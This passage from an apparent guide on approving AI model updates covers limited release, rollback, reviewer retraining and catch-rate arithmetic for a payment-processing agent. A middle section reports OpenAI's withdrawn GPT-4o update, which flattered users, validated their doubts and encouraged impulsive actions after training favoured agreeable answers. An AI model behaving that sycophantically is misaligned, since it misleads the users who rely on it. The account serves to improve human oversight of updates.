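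Limited release mainly protects against large failures. Five percent of the month's payments is 500, of which two or three would be wrong at the old error rate. Five wrong payments might mean the rate had doubled, but the old rate would produce at least five in about one month in nine. The clerks keep checking every payment during this stage. The manager on duty shouldn't wait for statistical proof before rolling back the update.

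Rolling back to the earlier version does not recover money already lost. It is also a change in itself, as Knight Capital found, so the company should rehearse it before the limited release. The company also has to finish testing and the limited release while the old version is still available. Two weeks of offline testing, two weeks of running both versions in parallel and four weeks of limited release take 56 days. A company that starts on the day Anthropic gives notice could have only four days left before rollback becomes impossible.

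### What an update does to the reviewers

People who work with an agent learn where it goes wrong. A clerk may know that it often misreads handwritten invoices but never confuses currencies, so she checks the handwriting and skips the currency. If the new version reads handwriting well but sometimes confuses currencies, her habits will lead her to check the wrong thing.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Online workers decided whether to accept a program's recommendations in a simulated production task, and learned from experience which objects it got wrong. Partway through, the researchers introduced a more accurate program. When it made errors on objects where workers had learned to trust the old one, the team's results got worse. The researchers proposed measuring compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version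 also gets right. In the table of 1,000 cases, that is 880 out of 900, or 97.8%.

The errors in the experiment were unusually easy to learn because they followed a simple pattern and the workers got feedback on their decisions. Clerks rarely hear about a wrong payment, so they may have a vaguer idea of the agent's weaknesses and less to unlearn after an update. But with so little feedback, they will also take longer to notice that the weaknesses have changed.

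An updated model can make fewer errors and still increase losses if reviewers catch fewer of the new ones. At present the agent makes 50 wrong payments a month and the clerks catch 60% of them, so 20 get through. Suppose the new version fixes 30 of the 50 but introduces 15 new ones, for a total of 35, or 30% fewer. If the clerks still catch 60% of the familiar errors but only 10% of the new ones, an average of 8 familiar and 13.5 new errors get through. At an average of $20,000 per wrong payment, the monthly loss rises from $400,000 to $430,000.

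The company should therefore train its clerks on the regressions it found, before the limited release begins. Telling them only that the new version is more accurate might well make them less careful. They need to see the payments the new version got wrong, practise on similar ones, and know which day the agent changes.

The old catch rate also no longer applies, because it measured how well the clerks caught the previous agent's mistakes. The company needs to seed errors again and should score the familiar and new kinds separately, because a combined score could stay near 60% while the clerks missed almost every error of the new kind. Fifty seeded errors of each kind would be enough for a first estimate.

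### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's release of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows that an approval can go wrong even when people test the model and somebody notices a problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran automated tests and safety evaluations before release, had experts use the model, and tried it on a small number of users.

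OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users by agreeing with them, and the testers didn't name it as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague doubts, and it released the update.

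OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

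OpenAI believes the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The small user trial also measured what people liked, so it added little protection against the same fault.

OpenAI then changed its approval process:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it.
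- It would block a launch on the basis of testers' judgement even if the figures looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases an early trial with volunteers.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't proactively announced this one.

This is OpenAI's own account, and hindsight makes the testers' doubt look more decisive than it was. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If every vague doubt blocked a release, few updates would go out, but a doubt is a good reason to spend another week looking for its cause, especially when the old version still works.

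At the payment company, the tester's report should have a section for doubts that the scores don't reflect, and the head of accounts payable should answer each one in writing before she signs. For example, if the tester writes that the new version seems too ready to accept suppliers' claims, the company could test it on fifty invoices whose covering notes falsely say that an earlier payment never arrived.

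### Staying or moving

Keeping the old version costs money, even though it feels safer. If the clerks also caught 60% of the new version's errors, only 14 of its 35 wrong payments would get through each month, and switching would save the company $120,000 a month. Each month of testing would then cost far more in continued errors than in testers' time.

If the clerks catch a fraction *c* of the 15 new errors, the new version lets through 8 + 15 × (1 − *c*) wrong payments, compared with 20 for the old one. Switching therefore reduces losses if *c* is above 20%. The head of accounts payable can estimate *c* with seeded errors before the full release.

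A company can split requests between the old and new models, but this has drawbacks. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of requests that looked most likely to be regressions back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The benefit was limited because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. The company would also have to maintain two approvals, and the arrangement would end when the vendor retired the old version.

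A company that hosts an open-weight model itself can keep it for as long as it likes, but must find and fix the model's weaknesses on its own. Other companies can only delay the change until the vendor retires their model. If they wait until the last moment, they may have to deal with the changes from several releases at once, with no time to investigate a tester's doubt. They should start testing when the vendor releases a suitable successor, which may be many months before the retirement notice.
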